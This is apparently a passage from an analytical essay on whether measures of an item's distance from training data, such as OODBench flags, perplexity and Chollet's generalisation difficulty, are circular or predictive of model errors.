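The top row shows the largest gap, but it is useless because ten coin tosses in place of A's answers would also give 0% and 100%, unless all ten came out the same. The other two rows could have come out differently, so we can learn something about A from them. The definition in the top row also can't classify an eleventh question until A has answered it.

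*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent research labels misclassified images as out-of-distribution (OOD) and correctly classified ones as in-distribution. This is harmless for building an error detector, which has to predict the errors from something else, such as the image. But it is circular to then explain the errors by saying that the images were OOD.

### Objects that other models fail to recognise

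OODBench is a set of about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about what a photograph contains. The models it tests were trained on so many images that hardly any kind of object is new to them. Lin and colleagues therefore count an object as OOD if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form, since the models probably learned little about such cases in training.

To find these objects, they ran CLIP and BLIP-2 on photographs of everyday scenes and city streets in which people had labelled the objects. Both models score how well each label matches an image. A model flags an object if the correct label scores below 0.05 or below another label. The table shows how accurately four other models answered questions about the objects.

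| Model | Not flagged | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 hardly recognise are also difficult for newer models, even though the newer models might have had different weaknesses. This result doesn't depend much on which models are used to select the objects. When Lin and colleagues replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other models on one of the photograph collections, the accuracy of four tested models changed by at most 2.2 points.

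However, the tested models' errors influenced two of the choices behind the benchmark. Lin and colleagues tried flagging objects with one, two, three and four models. Accuracy was generally lowest with two, which they took as a sign that the objects flagged by two models came closest to the true OOD data. They also chose the threshold of 0.05 partly because it gave the widest gap in accuracy between objects flagged by one model and those flagged by both (7.4 points, compared with under 2 at lower thresholds). They measured that gap on Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the ten models in the main test.

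Outsiders can't inspect the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini, so Lin and colleagues rely on the drop in accuracy. Both models did significantly worse on flagged objects, and their drops were similar to those of two open models, so the researchers infer that the data is OOD for GPT-4o and Gemini too. They state that the drop is a symptom of OOD data, not their definition of it, but small or blurred objects could cause the same drop. The similarity is also loose. GPT-4o's drop differed from the open models' average by 4.7 to 6.1 points, which counted as equivalent because the tolerance was 7.

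Training data provides better evidence. Lin and colleagues applied the same flags to the training photographs of COCO, a public collection that many open models are trained on. For 50 models with published training sources, they checked whether any text about a photograph, such as a caption or conversation, mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the models, the upper confidence limit on the share of flagged objects mentioned was at most 5%. These models had trained on photographs from COCO, but with text that rarely mentioned the flagged objects.

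This check doesn't use the tested models' errors, and it could have failed. It would be more convincing alongside the same figure for unflagged objects, because captions leave out much of what a photograph contains. The 50 models also aren't all independent, since seven of them are different sizes of InternVL2.5 and presumably learned from much the same data.

Lin and colleagues also tried to show that the flagged objects aren't merely hard. For comparison, they built a set of hard objects from those in COCO for which an object detector's confidence was lowest, then tested nine models on both sets. Accuracy dropped by an average of about 19 points on each. Drops for individual models ranged from 6 points (Gemini) to 33 (LLaVA-NeXT) on the hard objects, and from 12 to 28 on the flagged objects. The models that lost the most accuracy on one set tended to lose less on the other.

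The researchers conclude that the flagged objects are different in kind. But both sets consist of objects that a model had trouble with, so the comparison may only show that an object detector and CLIP have trouble with different things.

### A horizon equivalent to failure

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that language models can't generate valid scientific data beyond a certain limit. A task lies beyond this horizon if it meets at least one of three conditions:

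- The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data.
- The task requires causal reasoning that the model hasn't learned from its training data.
- The task depends on information from after the training data ends.

Their definition also equates lying beyond the horizon with the model being unable to perform the task reliably. Experiments should test whether these conditions lead to failure, but the definition assumes that they do. The equivalence is false for image classifiers, because almost all ordinary test images lie outside the hull and networks still classify most of them correctly.

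Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial language model can calculate the hull of its training data. Kimuya and colleagues instead argue that no weighted average of texts about resistors, diodes and random noise could reproduce the data from their experiment. They also take the model's failure as a sign that the task lay beyond the horizon.

A model's success would not easily count against the proposal either. Kimuya and colleagues would accept that a future model had crossed the horizon only if it had a new design, such as a built-in physics simulator. They would not accept better scores on tasks inside the hull as evidence. If a conventional model succeeded at a task, a defender could always reply that the task must have been inside the horizon.

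The experiment by Kimuya and colleagues provides independent evidence because it compares a language model's output with physical measurements. They recorded voltage and current during short circuits in a small circuit containing diodes. They then had the model write programs to generate such data, working first from a few basic voltages and currents and then from the full experimental procedure.

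In the real data, the readings deviated from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, partly because voltage and current readings each have their own noise. In the data generated without the procedure, the deviation was about $5\times10^{-17}$ ohms, the size of a computer's rounding errors, because the program had calculated one quantity from the others instead of simulating separate measurements. With the full procedure, all the generated voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, so the data missed the range in which the diodes make the circuit nonlinear.

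Distance from the training data may not be the cause of these failures, though they are real and would mislead a scientist who mistook such data for measurements. Kimuya and colleagues place ordinary Ohm's law well inside the hull, yet each reading from an ordinary resistor also has its own noise. One could ask the same model to simulate those readings. If it left out the noise there too, the novelty of the diode circuit would not explain the mistake. A comparison with physicists would also help, since a physicist who had never measured the circuit would have to invent the data too.

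Kimuya and colleagues make one testable prediction, that errors will grow gradually as a task approaches the horizon and performance will collapse abruptly beyond it. To test this, someone would have to decide which tasks lie within the horizon and which lie beyond it before running the model.

### Perplexity as a distance

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so it seems a natural way to find texts unlike the training data. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

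$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives each token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. One objection to using perplexity as a distance is that it is circular, because the "distant" texts are then just those the model predicts poorly.

The objection is correct if the task is to predict the text. Language models are trained to reduce the logarithm of perplexity, so high perplexity is the failure itself. But if the task is to solve a mathematics problem, perplexity doesn't determine whether the solution is right, and it may or may not predict errors. In tests by Mondorf and colleagues, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B's answers predicted its errors slightly worse than guessing, which couldn't happen if high perplexity and error were the same by definition.

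Perplexity has another weakness as a distance, which has nothing to do with circularity. Suppose a source produces tokens independently with probabilities $P$, and the model assigns them probabilities $Q$. For a long text, the logarithm of the perplexity approaches

$$H(P)+D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The first term is the *entropy* of the source, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the source and the model. For example, a model trained on endless random digits gives each digit a probability of 1/10. A new string of random digits then has a perplexity of 10, although it is just like the training data. If another source repeats one token and the model gives it a probability of 1/2 each time, the perplexity is only 2, but all of it comes from the divergence.

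### Grades of circularity

Measures differ in how much they depend on models' results, and this determines what they can forecast.

| Whose results enter the measure | Example | What the measure can forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model's, on the same items | calling a question far because the model got it wrong | nothing about those items |
| Other models', on the same items | flags from CLIP and BLIP-2 | how a new model will do on those items |
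| The tested model's, on other items | a direction in the activations fitted to earlier harm scores | how that model will do on new items |
| No model's | nearest-neighbour distance, human working time | how any model will do on any item |

Other models' results are useful to the extent that models share weaknesses, as they largely do on METR's tasks. But these results can't help with a question that no model has attempted.

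A model's results on other items can help with such a question if the old and new items are related. Zhou and colleagues made forecasts from rubrics and a model's earlier answers, and these forecasts were more accurate for familiar tasks than for new benchmarks.

A distance measure that uses no model results can be applied most widely, but it may not predict anything. In Moisio and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose with compound divergence, although one would expect accuracy to fall as distance increases.

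A measure can also fall between two grades. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't use any model's results, but if a researcher picks the network layer where it correlates best with the tested model's errors, the measure then depends partly on those errors. The choice of threshold in OODBench had a similar effect. Such choices can make results look stronger than they would be on new data, though they don't make the results true by definition.

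### The defence from psychometrics

Measures built from outcomes are normal in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. A testing organisation can try out a question on one group of candidates, use item response theory to estimate its difficulty from their answers, and then predict how later candidates will do on it. The estimate is informative because later candidates' answers could prove it wrong.

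Difficulty scales for language models can be tested the same way. The scale from Kordi and colleagues held for two models left out of the estimates, but the difficulties that Dhar and colleagues estimated in one language often did not carry over to another.

This defence justifies calling an item difficult, but not calling it distant from the training data. If most students fail an exam question, it was hard for them, but one has to check the syllabus to find out whether the course covered it. Lin and colleagues did a similar check by searching the training captions, which gives better evidence about distance than GPT-4o's drop in accuracy.

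### Similar in what respect

A measure that doesn't use outcomes has to rely on some notion of similarity between items. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay from the early 1970s, that calling two things similar means almost nothing until we say in what respects they are similar. He gave the example of luggage at an airport. An onlooker may compare the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner, so which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

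Counting shared properties doesn't avoid the problem if every possible group of things defines a property, namely membership in that group. Among $n$ things, any two belong together in $2^{n-2}$ groups, because each of the other $n-2$ things can be in or out. For example, among a sketch of a dog, a photograph of a dog and a sketch of a cat, each pair shares two groups, the pair itself and the group of all three. By this count, no pair is more similar than another.

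Most of these groups are arguably arbitrary, and only some properties, such as being a sketch or showing a dog, should count. Someone then has to choose those properties and decide how much weight each gets. With an embedding, these choices are implicit in the data and task used to train its network. A classifier's embedding reflects which features helped it give the right labels, so outcomes have shaped it even if nobody uses the tested model's errors.

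Goodman's argument therefore doesn't rule out defining distance without using a model's results. Keysers and colleagues did this by choosing in advance which features of sentences to compare, listing the rules that generate each one. But Goodman's argument does mean that no distance is neutral, and the only way to find out whether the chosen features matter for a model's errors is to test whether the distance predicts those errors.

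### Generalisation difficulty

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI systems, proposed a definition in 2019 that compares solutions instead of inputs. It uses *algorithmic information theory*, in which the complexity $H(s)$ of a string $s$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The conditional complexity $H(s\mid t)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when given $t$. Chollet defines the *generalisation difficulty* of a task as

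$$GD=\frac{H(\mathrm{Sol}\mid \mathrm{TrainSol})}{H(\mathrm{Sol})}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Sol}$ is the shortest program that reaches the required level of skill in the test situations, and $\mathrm{TrainSol}$ is the shortest program that performs best in the training situations. If the test solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but 100 bits given the training solution, the difficulty is 0.1. If the training solution doesn't help, the difficulty is 1.

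Unlike a distance computed on inputs, generalisation difficulty can reflect concept shift. In the example of the repeating function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, all the test points lay outside the hull of the training points. If the sine formula is the shortest program that fits the training data, it also solves the test, so the generalisation difficulty is close to 0. If the true function had levelled off just beyond the training data, the test solution would need extra instructions, and the difficulty would be higher for the same inputs.

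This measure doesn't use any model's results, but it requires a correct solution to the test task. Like the similarity score for ligand poses, it can't be computed when the solution is unknown, which is when people most need a forecast.

A more basic obstacle is that no program can compute $H$ for every string. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the complexity of the string it prints would be below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

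We can still find upper limits, since a string's complexity is at most the length of any program that outputs it. But dividing one upper limit by another doesn't give a limit on the ratio. If the shortest programs are 100 and 1,000 bits long, the difficulty is 0.1. A search that found programs of 300 and 1,200 bits would give 0.25, and one that found programs of 110 and 2,200 bits would give 0.05.

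The values also depend on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but for short solutions that amount may be larger than the complexity itself. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from their list of operations, their search returned a different, incorrect formula. Choosing a language is therefore the same kind of decision as choosing Goodman's respects.

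*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) points out that Chollet proves no theorems with this formalism and calls the exercise unconvincing and, in a sense, unsound. One gap is that several programs may tie for the shortest training solution. Some may help with the test more than others, so the formula needs a rule for choosing between them.

Some related quantities can be computed, such as *Levin's Kt*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A search can therefore rule out slow programs and eventually find the minimum. The *C-test*, an early intelligence test made of sequences, used Kt to calculate the difficulty of each item without using anyone's results. In preliminary experiments, people did worse on items with higher calculated difficulty and solved very few from level 8 upwards. Difficulty calculated this way can therefore predict how people perform, at least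 on short artificial sequences. But Kt doesn't depend on what the test-taker has already seen, so it can't measure distance from training data.
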